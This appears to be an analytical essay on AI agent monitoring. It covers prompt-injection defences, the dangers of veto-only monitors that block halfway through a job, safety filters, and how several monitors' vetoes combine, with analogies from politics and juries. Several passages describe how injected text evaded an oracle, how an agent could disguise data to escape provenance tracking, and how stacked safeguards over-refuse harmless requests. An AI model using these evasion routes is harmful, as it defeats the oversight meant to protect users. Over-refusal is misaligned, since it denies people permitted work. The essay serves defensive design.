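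They tested it on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in areas such as banking and office work. It has 97 ordinary tasks and 629 cases in which planted text is meant to hijack the agent. The table shows results with GPT-4.1 as both the agent and the oracle. The strict version refuses everything that the full version would defer. CaMeL is an earlier defence that turns the user's request into a fixed program before the agent reads any untrusted material.

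| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 82.7% | 59.8% |
| CaMeL | 0.2% | 38.0% | 40.7% |
| Kairos, strict version | About the same as full Kairos | 42.7% | 34.7% |
| Kairos | 2.7% | 85.1% | 69.5% |

Without an attack, the agent completed slightly more tasks with Kairos than without it, but the difference was about two tasks in a single run and may well be chance. In the runs without an attack, the policy released 83 per cent of actions by itself. The strict version refused the rest, which halved the number of completed tasks, since a task can fail if a single necessary step does. The oracle refused only one of the actions the policy deferred.

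This is strong evidence that a monitor shouldn't refuse every action it can't verify, but weaker evidence that waiting helps. The strict version lacks both the delay and the oracle, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects. An oracle that ruled on each doubtful action immediately might have let many of the same tasks succeed. Hempel and colleagues also note that no existing benchmark builds attacks out of steps that each look legitimate, which is where waiting should help most. Their tests used simulated tools instead of the virtual machine, so the results mainly evaluate the policy and the oracle.

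Kairos did less well on AgentDyn, a set of more open-ended tasks. It cut successful attacks from 37.8 to 1.7 per cent and hardly affected the agent's work when there was no attack. But under attack, the agent completed only 37.1 per cent of its tasks, compared with 55.5 per cent without a defence. Later steps often depended on an action that Kairos was still holding. Tasks that had to continue past one held action succeeded 90 per cent as often as usual, but those that had to continue past two or more succeeded only 62 per cent as often. An attacker who fails to hijack the agent may therefore still disrupt its work, and the researchers do not analyse such attacks.

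The oracle can also make mistakes, partly because it has to read untrusted text to decide. When an attacker rewrote the planted text over six rounds to get past Kairos, 8.8 per cent of attacks succeeded. These exploited tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document, so the oracle mistook the attacker's instructions in the document for the user's. Kairos also traces where data came from by matching text, so an agent that deliberately disguised a secret could hide its origin, and the policy might then release it.

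Some actions can't wait. When an agent requests a web page, it usually needs the contents before it can go on, and a stand-in reply would be useless. Kairos therefore has to decide whether to allow the request before sending it, with no more evidence than an ordinary monitor would have. The request can do harm because the address may contain stolen data. The same problem arises with any message whose answer determines the agent's next step.

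Even when Kairos can hold an action, the hold may end before evidence against the action appears. The prototype keeps only one group of held actions at a time, so if the agent attempts another doubtful action, the oracle has to rule on the earlier ones first. Such early rulings could become common in a long job with a lot of untrusted material.

Holding an action also assumes that nothing gets worse in the meantime. A change to a file can usually wait a few minutes, but a command to a moving machine often can't.

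## When is stopping an action itself dangerous?

The argument that veto-only monitors are low risk assumes that blocking an action leaves the world as it was. This assumption fails if the world keeps changing while the agent waits, if the agent has done only part of a job, or if the blocked action would have stopped some other harm. For example, an agent that finds a virus may try to cut the infected computer off from the network. A monitor could easily mistake this for sabotage and block it, and the virus would spread while the agent looked for another way to contain it.

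### A block halfway through a job

Suppose an online shop uses a secret key to reach its database, and the owner asks an agent to replace the key. The agent revokes the old key, creates a new one and tries to install it in the shop's settings. The monitor allows the first two steps but blocks the third, because writing a secret into a live system looks risky. The shop is still using the revoked key, so every order fails until someone installs a working one.

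If the monitor had allowed all three steps, the shop would have been down for a few seconds. If it had refused the whole job, the old key would still work. The long outage happens only because the monitor allowed part of the job. It would happen even if the monitor was right to block the third step, for instance because the agent was about to put the key in a file anyone could read.

The harm done by a wrongful block changes during a job, so the blocking threshold should change too. Suppose that missing a harmful action is 99 times as bad as wrongly refusing the job at the start, but only as bad as the outage caused by wrongly blocking the last step. The monitor should then block the first step if the probability that it is harmful exceeds 1 per cent, but block the last step only if that probability exceeds 50 per cent. A monitor that uses the 1 per cent threshold throughout will block far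 too readily in the middle of a job.

A different order of steps removes most of the danger:

| Steps completed before the block | Agent revokes the old key first | Agent revokes the old key last |
|---|---|---|
| None | Shop runs on the old key | Shop runs on the old key |
| One | Shop is down | Shop runs on the old key |
| Two | Shop is down | Shop runs on the new key, but the old one still works |

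The right-hand column is clearly better for a routine key replacement. But if a thief has the old key, blocking the last step leaves the thief with access to the database. The owner might then prefer to revoke the old key first and accept an outage.

### Undoing half-finished work

Databases avoid half-finished work with all-or-nothing changes called atomic transactions. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) applies the idea to an agent's whole task. The task "commits", or becomes final, only if it meets the required conditions; otherwise, the software reverses its effects or compensates for them. In *Atomix*, Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) point out that most agent software treats each action as final once the tool has replied, so a fault midway through a task leaves some changes in place. Atomix groups the actions that belong together and commits them only when the group is complete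 and no earlier conflicting work can still arrive.

With this arrangement, a block on installing the new key would also cancel the revocation of the old one. But like Kairos, it must be able to hold changes back. If the database company revokes the old key as soon as it gets the request, a later block can't cancel the revocation.

An older remedy, the saga, lets each step take effect immediately. As *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) explains, a saga splits a long transaction into smaller ones and gives each a compensating action that can undo its effects. If an agent books a flight and the monitor then blocks the hotel booking, the compensating action is to cancel the flight.

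Some actions can't be undone. Many services can't restore a revoked key, and nobody can make a recipient forget an email. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) therefore sorts actions in advance into those that software can compensate for fully, partly or not at all, and requires explicit authorisation for the last group. Even where undoing is possible, few designs provide for it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any way to roll back changes.

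If a monitor can block compensating actions, it may stop the clean-up halfway too, but if it has to let them through, a hijacked agent could pass off something harmful as a clean-up. One solution is that before each step runs, the monitor approves both the step and the exact action that would undo it. This is harder in systems where a language model works out the compensating action only after something has failed, because the model may get the details wrong.

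### When it is already too late to stop

A monitor can also block an action too late. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) describes the basic problem of safety-critical control, which is that an action may break no rule now and still lead to a state from which disaster is unavoidable.

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stationary lorry, and its brakes can slow it by 8 metres per second every second. Its stopping distance is *v*²/2*a*, where *v* is its speed and *a* its maximum braking, so it needs 20²/16 = 25 metres. If the lorry is *d* metres away, the car's safety margin is

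*h* = *d* − *v*²/2*a*.

Once *h* is negative, the brakes can't prevent a collision.

Suppose an AI agent is driving a car, and a monitor checks its actions every half second, during which the car travels 10 metres. One kind of monitor blocks an action only if it would cause a crash before the next check. Another kind also blocks actions that would leave the car unable to stop in time to avoid a later crash.

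| Distance to the lorry | Margin *h* | Monitor that looks one step ahead | Monitor that checks whether braking will still work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 15 m | Allows | Allows |
| 30 m | 5 m | Allows | Brakes, and the car stops 5 m short |
| 20 m | −5 m | Allows | |
| 10 m | −15 m | Blocks | |

By the time the first monitor blocks, the car would hit the lorry at about 56 km/h even with full braking. But a block alone only rejects the agent's command and doesn't apply the brakes, so the car would roll into the lorry at nearly full speed.

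Engineers call the second kind of monitor a safety filter. It watches another controller's commands and changes them when necessary to keep the system safe. Many filters use a control barrier function, a number like *h* that stays at or above zero as long as the system is safe. The filter lets *h* fall, but more slowly the closer it gets to zero. In symbols,

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*kh*,

where *k* sets how late the filter may step in. If *k* is 2 per second and *h* is 15 metres, the margin may shrink by up to 30 metres per second. At a steady speed it shrinks by only 20, so the filter does nothing. If *h* is 5 metres and the car is still at full speed, the margin may shrink by only 10 metres per second, and the filter has to apply the brakes at half strength.

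Finding a suitable function is hard for a complicated machine with limited brakes and steering. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods that start instead from a known backup policy, such as "brake hard and stay put". In one method, model predictive shielding, the filter predicts what would happen if the agent acted until the next check and the backup then took over. If the whole predicted path is safe and ends somewhere the system can safely stay, the filter allows the action. Otherwise, it runs the backup immediately.

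The filter resembles a veto in that it only accepts or rejects actions, but a rejection also starts a backup manoeuvre that the filter has already checked. Before allowing an action, the filter verifies that the backup will still work afterwards, so it can always reject the next action safely. A monitor without a known backup can't make this check because it can't determine which states it could recover from.

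A filter whose only backup is braking will brake even if the agent is planning to steer around the lorry. Kim and colleagues identify this as a major source of unnecessary intervention, and a poor backup makes it worse. The guarantee also depends on an accurate model of the machine. If a wet road halves the car's braking, the car needs 50 metres to stop, so even the 40-metre check comes too late.

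### A guardrail that corrects actions

Pandya, Bland and colleagues built ReGuard, a safety filter for language-model agents that replaces a dangerous action with a safer one. They presented it in *From Refusal to Recovery* at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI).

ReGuard starts from a measure of how far the system is from failure. For a car, this is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge, and for a shopping agent, it is the budget minus the total in the cart. ReGuard then estimates the smallest value this measure will reach if the agent takes a proposed action and ReGuard acts as safely as it can from then on. If the estimate is zero or less, ReGuard replaces the action with the one that has the highest estimate.

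The researchers trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, to make these estimates from text descriptions. They used reinforcement learning in a simulator, so the model learned from the results of its own attempts. ReGuard's training counts only the worst moment of each attempt, so a long stretch of good driving can't make up for a crash, as it could in ordinary reinforcement learning, which adds up rewards.

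One shopping test shows why looking ahead matters. The cart held seven items worth $469.89, the budget was $50, and the agent could remove only five items before checkout. An unguarded Llama model removed items costing $68.50, $23.95 and $14.47. Each removal lowered the total, but the agent could then remove only two of the four remaining items, and the two cheapest cost $50.99 together, so it could no longer meet the budget. It finished at $118.98, while ReGuard finished at $40.94.

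ReGuard stayed within the budget for seven of eight starting carts, compared with five for the unguarded model. GPT-4o also managed seven without special training, so this test provides little evidence about whether agents need ReGuard. The checkout deadline also makes inaction dangerous by design. In a real shop, a monitor could usually refuse to pay and leave the cart as it was.

The driving tests are stronger evidence. When ReGuard drove a simulated car past obstacles, it reached the goal in 77.3 per cent of runs and failed in 18.8 per cent. A version given the exact position and surroundings of the car succeeded in 85.2 per cent. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning succeeded in 39.5 per cent, though newer models may do better.

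The researchers also used ReGuard to supervise three other Llama models and compared it with a flag-and-block guardrail modelled on Llama Guard. They trained this guardrail to predict whether the next action would cause a crash. It had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended whenever it blocked an action, and a real car can't end a drive that way. The agents reached their goals no more often than without a guardrail. ReGuard had the highest success rate with all three models.

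Adding a recovery policy to the flag-and-block guardrail barely helped, even when that policy could drive well by itself. The guardrail checked only one step ahead, so it often flagged danger too late for any recovery. Designers who add a good fallback to an existing monitor therefore also need to make the monitor account for how much time the fallback needs.

ReGuard also sometimes intervened too late. It flagged as unsafe only 56 per cent of the actions after which its own recovery attempts failed. It also needs a simulator that reliably shows which actions lead to harm, and few exist for office work or programming. ReGuard chooses actions itself, so the argument that veto-only monitors are low-risk doesn't apply to it.

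Some designs for software agents give the monitor a smaller role. *LEANGUARD* (2026) searches for a change to the agent's command that preserves the user's intent and provably satisfies the policy. In *OSGuard* (2026), as in auto mode, the agent receives a reason for the block and tries another action. That works if a web page stays the same while the agent reconsiders, but a moving car will be in a different state by then.

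### Cars that brake for no reason

Automatic emergency braking is a safety filter that millions of people already use. It brakes if the driver seems about to hit something. If it brakes by mistake, the car may stop suddenly in fast traffic, with other vehicles close behind.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has investigated several automatic emergency braking systems. NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) covers about 250,000 Daimler lorries. The agency reviewed 347 reports of possible false braking, of which 24 involved a crash, 13 an alleged injury and one a death. Daimler replied that most false activations are very brief and slow the lorry by five miles per hour. For Honda's CR-V and Accord, NHTSA counted 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that may relate to false braking. That investigation covers over 3 million vehicles, according to CBT News'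 *NHTSA investigates over 3 million Honda vehicles after 47 crashes reported*. A third case, in NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025), involves about 295,000 other Hondas and three alleged crashes. These reports are under investigation, and NHTSA has not established that false braking caused every crash.

The benefits are much larger. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), a study by carmakers and the US government, found that cars with automatic braking ran into the vehicle in front 49 per cent less often. For crashes with a fatal or serious injury, the reduction was 42 per cent. The study recorded about 115,000 cars with automatic braking that had hit the vehicle in front. Without the system, there would have been roughly 226,000, so it prevented about 111,000 crashes. The two Honda investigations list 50 possible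 crashes from false braking. The figures cover different sets of cars, and many crashes are never reported to NHTSA, but even if only one in a hundred were reported, the total would be about 5,000.

That comparison can't show whether automatic braking causes cars to be hit from behind more often, because PARTS had no data on how far people drove and used the number of times a car was hit from behind as a measure of how much it was on the road. An earlier study, Cicchino's *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems* (2017), did find such an increase. Among cars on American roads between 2010 and 2014, those with a warning and automatic braking hit the vehicle in front 50 per cent less often than those without, but were hit from behind 20 per cent more often.

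If the same were true of the newer cars, the PARTS method would overstate the benefit, and the true reduction would be about 39 per cent. PARTS defends its method by citing comparisons with studies that measured distance driven. Cicchino's result doesn't show that false alarms caused the increase, since a car that brakes correctly can still surprise the driver behind. A simpler system that worked only at low speeds reduced both kinds of crash. Even with the 20 per cent increase, a car that would otherwise hit others as often as it was hit would be in 15 per cent fewer rear-end crashes overall.

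False braking does less damage when someone can quickly override it. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) closes an investigation into Tesla's cruise control and Autopilot, which are separate from emergency braking. Reports covered some 25,900 cars, which typically slowed by 10 to 20 miles per hour within a few seconds. Drivers usually overrode the braking by pressing the accelerator, and NHTSA identified no collisions. An AI agent running unattended overnight has no one to override a mistaken stop.

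### False shutdowns in factories

Chemical plants have automatic systems that shut down equipment when, for example, the pressure gets too high. Engineers call a shutdown without a real danger a spurious trip, and they classify the faults behind these trips as "safe failures" because the equipment ends up in its safe state. The reasoning behind veto-only monitors is similar.

The industry nevertheless treats spurious trips as a safety problem. The international standard IEC 61511 requires designers to set a maximum rate for them, according to Ye (2020) in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*. Frequent trips lead operators to distrust the system and bypass it. Each trip also forces people to investigate it and restart the plant, which gives them more chances to make a mistake. Ye adds that safety engineers often neglect the requirement because they concentrate on shutdowns that fail to happen.

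Restarting a stopped process is hazardous. According to an industry guideline cited by the US Chemical Safety Board, accidents are five times as frequent during start-up as in normal operation, though that figure is based on data from the early 1990s.

Equipment can also become dangerous while it is off. In 2002 a distillation column at a chemical plant in Mississippi exploded five weeks after workers had shut it down (the shutdown wasn't a spurious trip). They had left 1,200 gallons of a chemical inside and thought the column was isolated, but steam leaking through the valves kept heating the chemical until it decomposed. Three workers were injured.

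A shutdown that protects one machine can also endanger the system around it. Power stations disconnect from the grid when the voltage gets too high for their equipment, which can raise the voltage further for the stations still connected. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, from the association of European grid operators, describes a cascade of disconnections and rising voltage during the blackout in Spain and Portugal. The final report by ENTSO-E (2026) attributes the blackout to many interacting causes, not only the disconnections.

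### Is there a safe place to stop?

A designer can test for these dangers by checking whether the system has a safe resting state at every step where the monitor may intervene. A safe resting state is one in which the system can stay, without further action, until someone sorts out the problem. At each step, the designer supposes that the monitor blocks everything from then on and works out what state the system would be in an hour later and the next morning.

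Whether stopping an action is dangerous depends partly on how long help takes to arrive. If a monitor blocks the revocation of an old key, leaving it active overnight is harmless if nobody has stolen it, but a thief could use it to copy the whole database in that time. The danger also depends on the surroundings. A stationary car is usually safe in a car park but rarely safe in the fast lane of a motorway.

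Many programming jobs pass the test easily. If a monitor blocks an agent halfway through editing a private copy of some code, the copy can sit there for weeks. When a step fails the test, the designer can sometimes reorder the job, as with the shop's keys. Otherwise, the monitor could review the whole risky stretch in advance and approve the exact commands, so it doesn't have to interrupt. If conditions may change during the stretch, the system needs a tested backup action that works from every point in it and doesn't need the monitor's permission. If a step has none of these safeguards, a veto alone can do as much harm as the action it blocks, so a person should be standing by to take over before the agent is allowed to start.

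## What happens when several monitors each hold a veto?

A company that worries its monitor will miss harmful actions can add a second monitor and a third, and let each of them block an action by itself. Every action, harmful or harmless, then has to get past all of them.

### How the errors add up

Suppose each of *n* monitors wrongly blocks a share *p* of harmless actions, and their errors are independent. A harmless action gets past all of them with probability

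(1 − *p*)^*n*.

If each monitor wrongly blocks 2 per cent of harmless actions, ten of them together block about 18 per cent (1 − 0.98^10). To bring the total down to 2 per cent, the company would have to cut each monitor's rate to about 0.2 per cent, and the easiest way to do that is to let each monitor miss more harmful ones.

Adding monitors reduces misses much faster than it increases wrongful blocks. If each monitor misses 10 per cent of harmful actions, two together miss 1 per cent and three miss 0.1 per cent. But each new monitor has fewer harmful actions left to catch, because the first has caught most of them, and it still wrongly blocks almost as many harmless actions as the first did. The table assumes a million actions, one in a thousand of them harmful. The last column applies the reasoning behind the blocking threshold to each monitor in turn.

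| Monitor added | Further harmful actions stopped | Further harmless actions blocked | The monitor is worth adding if a miss is worse than a wrongful block by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 900 | 19,980 | 22 |
| Second | 90 | 19,580 | 218 |
| Third | 9 | 19,189 | 2,132 |

Real monitors are unlikely to be independent, because companies often build them from similar models and training data. Suppose half of each monitor's misses come from a blind spot they all share. Two monitors then miss about 5.3 per cent of harmful actions instead of 1 per cent, and even ten still miss 5 per cent. If their wrongful blocks are independent, the ten monitors still block 18 per cent of harmless actions. The best combination would be monitors that miss different harmful actions but wrongly block the same harmless ones.

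### Seven safeguards around one chatbot

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) measured how wrongful refusals combine. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open chatbot from 2023, and sent it 100 harmless requests written as counterparts to harmful ones. They counted a refusal whenever a request got no answer, whether a safeguard blocked it or the chatbot declined.

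| Arrangement | Harmless requests refused (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Chatbot alone | 8 |
| Chatbot with one safeguard | 8 to 39, depending on the safeguard |
| Refused with at least one of the seven, tested separately | 60 |
| Prediction if the seven refused independently | 81 |
| All seven together | 83 |

When tested separately, the safeguards often refused the same requests, and they refused 60 different requests in total. A company relying on those tests would have expected the full set to refuse only those 60, but it also refused another 23 that no safeguard had refused by itself.

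The measured figure is close to the prediction for independent safeguards, but this is largely a coincidence. Each safeguard's rate includes the chatbot's own refusals, so the prediction counts them seven times. If the chatbot refuses the same eight requests every time and we count them only once, the prediction falls to about 68 refusals, many fewer than the full set produced.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the extra refusals to interactions between the safeguards. Two of the seven safeguards change how the chatbot responds, so they aren't monitors in the sense used here. One adds instructions that make the chatbot readier to refuse, and the other runs several garbled copies of each request and follows the majority. If monitors could only veto and all judged the same fixed action, together they would block exactly what at least one of them blocks alone. Pooling the results of their separate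 tests would then correctly show what the whole set blocks. But an agent tries something else after a refusal, which gives the monitors a different action to judge, so a company still needs to test the whole set on complete jobs.

Removing the model that classifies harmful text did little to reduce refusals. That model led to 26 refusals by itself, but the other six safeguards still caused 82 without it. Five of the seven safeguards did not reduce the success of the attacks in the study, so some of the refusals brought no measurable protection.

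The full set of safeguards refused 398 of 400 harmless but suspicious-looking requests from OR-Bench. This is an extreme case, since a single safeguard was enough to bring refusals to 86 per cent. An agent doing routine office work would trigger far fewer refusals. Llama-2, a more cautious chatbot, refused half of the first 100 requests with no safeguards and all of them with seven.

### Is one approval enough?

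Giving every monitor a veto is only one way to combine their verdicts. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compared three ways for an organisation to choose projects. In a hierarchy, a project needs approval at every level, just as an action needs every monitor's approval when each holds a veto. In a polyarchy, one reviewer's approval is enough, even if another rejects the project. In a committee, a project needs a set number of votes.

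Suppose each reviewer accepts 90 per cent of good proposals and 20 per cent of bad ones, and the reviewers judge independently.

| Approvals needed | Good proposals accepted | Bad proposals accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer only | 90% | 20% |
| Both of two (hierarchy) | 81% | 4% |
| Either of two (polyarchy) | 99% | 36% |
| Two of three (committee) | 97.2% | 10.4% |

The committee does better than a single reviewer on both counts. The choice between the other arrangements depends on how common bad proposals are and how much harm they do. If one proposal in a thousand is bad, accepting a proposal when either of two reviewers approves is best as long as a miss is less than about 70 times as bad as a wrongful block. Requiring two of three approvals is best from there up to about 2,500 times, and requiring both of two approvals is best beyond that. These figures leave out the cost of each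 extra review, which Sah and Stiglitz include when they calculate the best size for each type of organisation. A later note, *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures*, concludes that organisations using a pure hierarchy or a pure polyarchy usually have a suboptimal system.

Voting suits monitors that all judge the same question, but it works badly for specialists. If one monitor can recognise a dangerous biological procedure and two others can't, the two shouldn't be able to outvote it. The specialist needs a veto within its own field, and the designer can reduce wrongful blocks by limiting that veto to the field.

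### Veto players

Monitors may also block an action because they have different rules, even if none makes a mistake. Political scientists have a theory about similar disagreements in governments. Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, defines a veto player as a person or group that must agree before the status quo can change. For an ordinary American law, the veto players are the House, the Senate and the president. In a coalition government, each party is usually a veto player.

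*Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000) represents policies as points in space. Each veto player has an ideal point and prefers whichever policy is closer to it. The winset of the status quo is the set of alternatives that every veto player prefers to the status quo. If the winset is empty, the status quo cannot change. The core is the set of policies that no alternative can defeat. If the policies lie on a line and each veto player is a single person, the core is everything between the two most distant ideal points, because any move away from a policy in that range takes the policy further from at least one player's ideal point.

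Suppose a government is deciding how many percentage points to add to a tax. One veto player would ideally add 2 points and another 5. The first will accept any increase of less than 4 points, since that is closer to 2 than no change is. The second will accept any increase of less than 10, so any increase of less than 4 can pass. A third veto player who would ideally cut the tax by 1 point would accept only cuts of less than 2 points, so no change could satisfy all three.

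| Ideal points of the veto players | Changes that can pass |
|---|---|
| 2 and 5 | Between 0 and 4 |
| 1 and 5 | Between 0 and 2 |
| 2, 3 and 5 | Between 0 and 4 |
| −1, 2 and 5 | None |

Moving one player from 2 to 1 increases the distance between the players and halves the winset, but adding a player at 3 has no effect. Under what Tsebelis calls the absorption rule, a new veto player makes no difference if their ideal point lies between those of existing players or, with two policy dimensions, inside the shape those points enclose.

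To prove this, suppose all the existing players prefer some policy X to the status quo, but the new player prefers the status quo. A line separates the points closer to X from those closer to the status quo. All the existing players are on X's side of the line and the new player is on the other side, so the new player can't be inside the shape the others enclose.

The number of veto players alone is therefore a poor guide to how much can change. Twenty players with ideal points between 2 and 5 leave at least as much room for change as two players at 2 and 5. Adding one player at −1 removes all of that room.

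### Tests of the theory

Tsebelis counted important labour laws in sixteen European countries and found that governments passed fewer of them when their veto players were further apart. Angelova, Bäck and colleagues (2018) used data from across countries and policy areas in *Veto player theory and reform making in Western Europe*, and found that distance between the most extreme parties significantly reduced reform in minimal winning cabinets, which are coalitions with no party to spare. The limit to these cabinets makes sense, since a larger coalition can sometimes pass a law without one of its members, who then doesn't really hold a veto.

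Until the Single European Act of 1987, every member government of what is now the European Union could in practice block a law in the Council of Ministers. The Act allowed a large enough majority to pass a law over some governments' objections, a rule called qualified majority voting. Hundreds of laws followed, and the single market was complete within five years. But governments that agreed to give up their vetoes presumably already wanted a single market, so the voting rule can't fully explain the progress.

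The theory suggests that the United States should pass fewer important laws when different parties control Congress and the presidency, but the political scientist David Mayhew found no significant difference. Tsebelis replies that the Senate's filibuster lets 41 of its 100 members block most bills, so the minority party nearly always has a veto, whoever is president. This is plausible, but he offered the explanation after the result was known.

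Germany's "Agenda 2010" is a similar case. In 2003 the government passed far-reaching changes to labour and welfare law despite the country's many veto players. *The political economy of Germany's "Agenda 2010" reforms* argues that three groups of veto players had taken turns to block reform for twenty years, and that the government could act only when all three were weak at once. But this kind of theory is hard to refute if researchers can decide afterwards who really had a veto. Ganghof (2003), reviewing such studies, notes that explanations based on vetoes are plausible before anyone tests them, because people with a veto will use it against policies that harm them. A stalled reform therefore isn't strong evidence for any particular account of who stalled it.

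When several monitors can each block an agent, an outsider who wants to stop it needs to trigger only one of them, so each monitor a company adds gives the outsider another target. Poland's parliament had a similar weakness. From the mid-seventeenth century, any member could use a right called the liberum veto to end a session and cancel everything it had passed, and foreign powers paid members to use it. Poland abolished the veto in 1791, four years before its neighbours finished dividing up the country, though the country had other weaknesses too.

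### How vetoes reduce the power to act

The sociologist James Coleman (1968), in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, measures a group's power to act under a voting rule as the share of all possible vote combinations that lead to action. This measure assumes nothing about what the members want. Leech (2002) explains in *The Use of Coleman's Power Indices to Inform the Choice of Voting* that *n* members can vote yes or no in 2^*n* ways. If they must be unanimous, only one of these leads to action, so a group of five has a power to act of 1 in 32.

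Two more measures describe a single member. The power to prevent action is the share of successful votes that the member could defeat by switching from yes to no. The power to initiate action is the share of failed votes that the member could rescue by switching from no to yes. The three measures for a group of five are as follows.

| Votes needed to act | Group's power to act | One member's power to prevent action | One member's power to initiate action |
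|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 1/32 | 1 | 1/31 |
| Any three | 1/2 | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Any one | 31/32 | 1/31 | 1 |

Leech illustrates the bottom row with a fire alarm, which any one person can set off. Five monitors with vetoes fit the top row because an agent's action needs all five approvals, and they fit the bottom row because any one monitor can stop it. Coleman mentions false alarms as an example of a nuisance that is hard to restrain, because one person can cause it but restraining it takes a collective decision.

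Coleman also found that the rules of the United Nations Security Council left it almost unable to act from the start, and that enlarging it reduced its power to act further. The original council had eleven members and needed seven votes, including those of all five permanent members. Only 57 of the 2,048 possible combinations of votes, or 2.8 per cent, met this requirement. With fifteen members and nine votes needed, the figure is 2.6 per cent. The five vetoes alone would limit the figure to 3.1 per cent, even if the other members had no say.

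These figures describe the rule and don't predict how often a group will act, because they treat a yes and a no as equally likely, whereas monitors approve nearly everything. If five independent monitors each wrongly block 0.4 per cent of harmless actions, as Claude Code's auto mode does, about 98 per cent of harmless actions get past all five. Coleman's index is more useful as a warning about cases where the monitors are unsure, because requiring unanimity then blocks almost everything.

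### Approving because the others approve

People who vote under a unanimity rule may take the other voters into account. In 1998 Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer applied this idea to juries that must be unanimous to convict. A juror's vote changes the outcome only if all the others vote guilty, so a strategic juror should consider what to believe if they do.

Suppose guilt and innocence are initially equally likely, and each of six jurors has private evidence that is right 70 per cent of the time. If one juror's evidence points to innocence but the other five vote guilty based on their own evidence, the odds of guilt are (0.7/0.3)^5 × (0.3/0.7), or about 30 to 1. The juror should therefore vote guilty despite their own evidence. But if every juror reasons like this, a guilty vote no longer reveals much about that juror's evidence, and requiring unanimity protects the defendant less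 than it seems to. Feddersen and Pesendorfer showed that a unanimous jury could convict more innocent people than one that decides by majority.

Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested this with juries of three and six people. Under unanimity, a large fraction of jurors did vote to convict when their own evidence pointed to innocence. But the juries convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule, the opposite of the prediction. A model in which jurors sometimes make mistakes could account for both results, which seems reasonable because one mistaken vote is enough to prevent a unanimous conviction. *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting*, which used larger juries, also found strategic voting, but generally less than the theory predicts.

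Majority rule plus a veto may keep the protection of a veto without encouraging people to hide their doubts. Under this rule, a member can vote no without blocking the proposal, or veto it outright. Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe compared this rule with unanimity in *Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory*. It did better in their experiments, as theory predicted, though the way they described it to participants seemed to affect the results.

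Most AI monitors judge an action without considering what other monitors will decide, so they have no reason to vote strategically. But their designers might produce a similar effect. A team that knows four other monitors will check each action may set a more lenient threshold for its own, and if all five teams do this, harmful actions can get through. A language model could also become more lenient if its instructions mention the other checks. Designers could borrow the rule Bouton and colleagues tested and let each monitor report either a doubt or a veto. A single veto or several doubts would stop an action, but one doubt wouldn't.

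Agreement is also weaker evidence when something may have misled all the judges at once. *When Consensus Acquits* points out that standard models of juries treat the judges' evidence as independent, but someone who controlled the whole court would arrange a unanimous verdict. The article uses this to explain a rule of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, which acquitted a defendant whom every judge had voted to convict. Monitors couldn't adopt this rule, because nearly every harmless action gets unanimous approval. But if five monitors run on the same model, planted text that deceives one will probably deceive them all, so five approvals may be little better evidence than one.

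### Do monitors behave like veto players?

Error rates often describe monitors better than ideal points do, because a classifier has no preferred policy. If a classifier blocks a harmless command because of its wording, the agent can often get the same work done with a different command, whereas rewording a tax increase won't make it acceptable to a party that opposes it.

Under the absorption rule, a monitor adds nothing if another already blocks everything it would block, but this can fail when monitors make errors. Suppose one monitor blocks payments above $50 and another blocks payments above $100. If both read every price correctly, the second never blocks a payment that the first would allow. If both sometimes misread prices, the second may wrongly block a $20 payment, but it may also catch a $5,000 payment that the first misread.

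The political theory fits much better when monitors have conflicting rules. In the earlier example of the shop moving its orders between databases, two sensible rules together left the agent with no way to finish. Such monitors behave like distant veto players, and the agent can't solve the problem by trying again. Ten monitors that each block 2 per cent of harmless actions through random error let about 82 per cent of harmless actions through, while two monitors that apply incompatible rules without error can let none through. A company that wants to avoid gridlock should therefore look for conflicts between rules before it considers the number of monitors.

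Monitors can be more rigid than veto players. Suppose a company keeps records of customers' conversations for ten years and asks an agent to shorten that period. A privacy monitor blocks any setting longer than 30 days. A security monitor blocks any setting shorter than 90 days, so that investigators can trace old break-ins. The agent proposes 90 days. A politician who cared about privacy would probably accept this because it is far shorter than ten years, but the privacy monitor blocks it for exceeding 30 days. The company therefore keeps the records for ten years, which is worse for privacy than 90 days and no better for security under the security monitor's rule.

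This happens because veto players compare a proposal with the status quo, whereas many monitors compare it with a fixed rule. A designer could let a monitor allow changes that reduce an existing violation. But the monitor would then need reliable information about the system's current state, and an agent might try to split a harmful change into steps that each look like an improvement. Both problems seem manageable for a setting such as the number of days, but they would be harder to handle for a rule about something vague, such as "harm".

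### When gridlock is useful

Gridlock blocks bad changes as well as good ones. Tsebelis argues that the value of policy stability depends on what you think of the status quo. Many economists value governments that can't easily change the rules, because businesses and workers can then plan around those rules. Research that Tsebelis cites found that countries with many veto players tended to keep their budget deficits at existing levels, whether high, as in Italy, or low, as in Switzerland.

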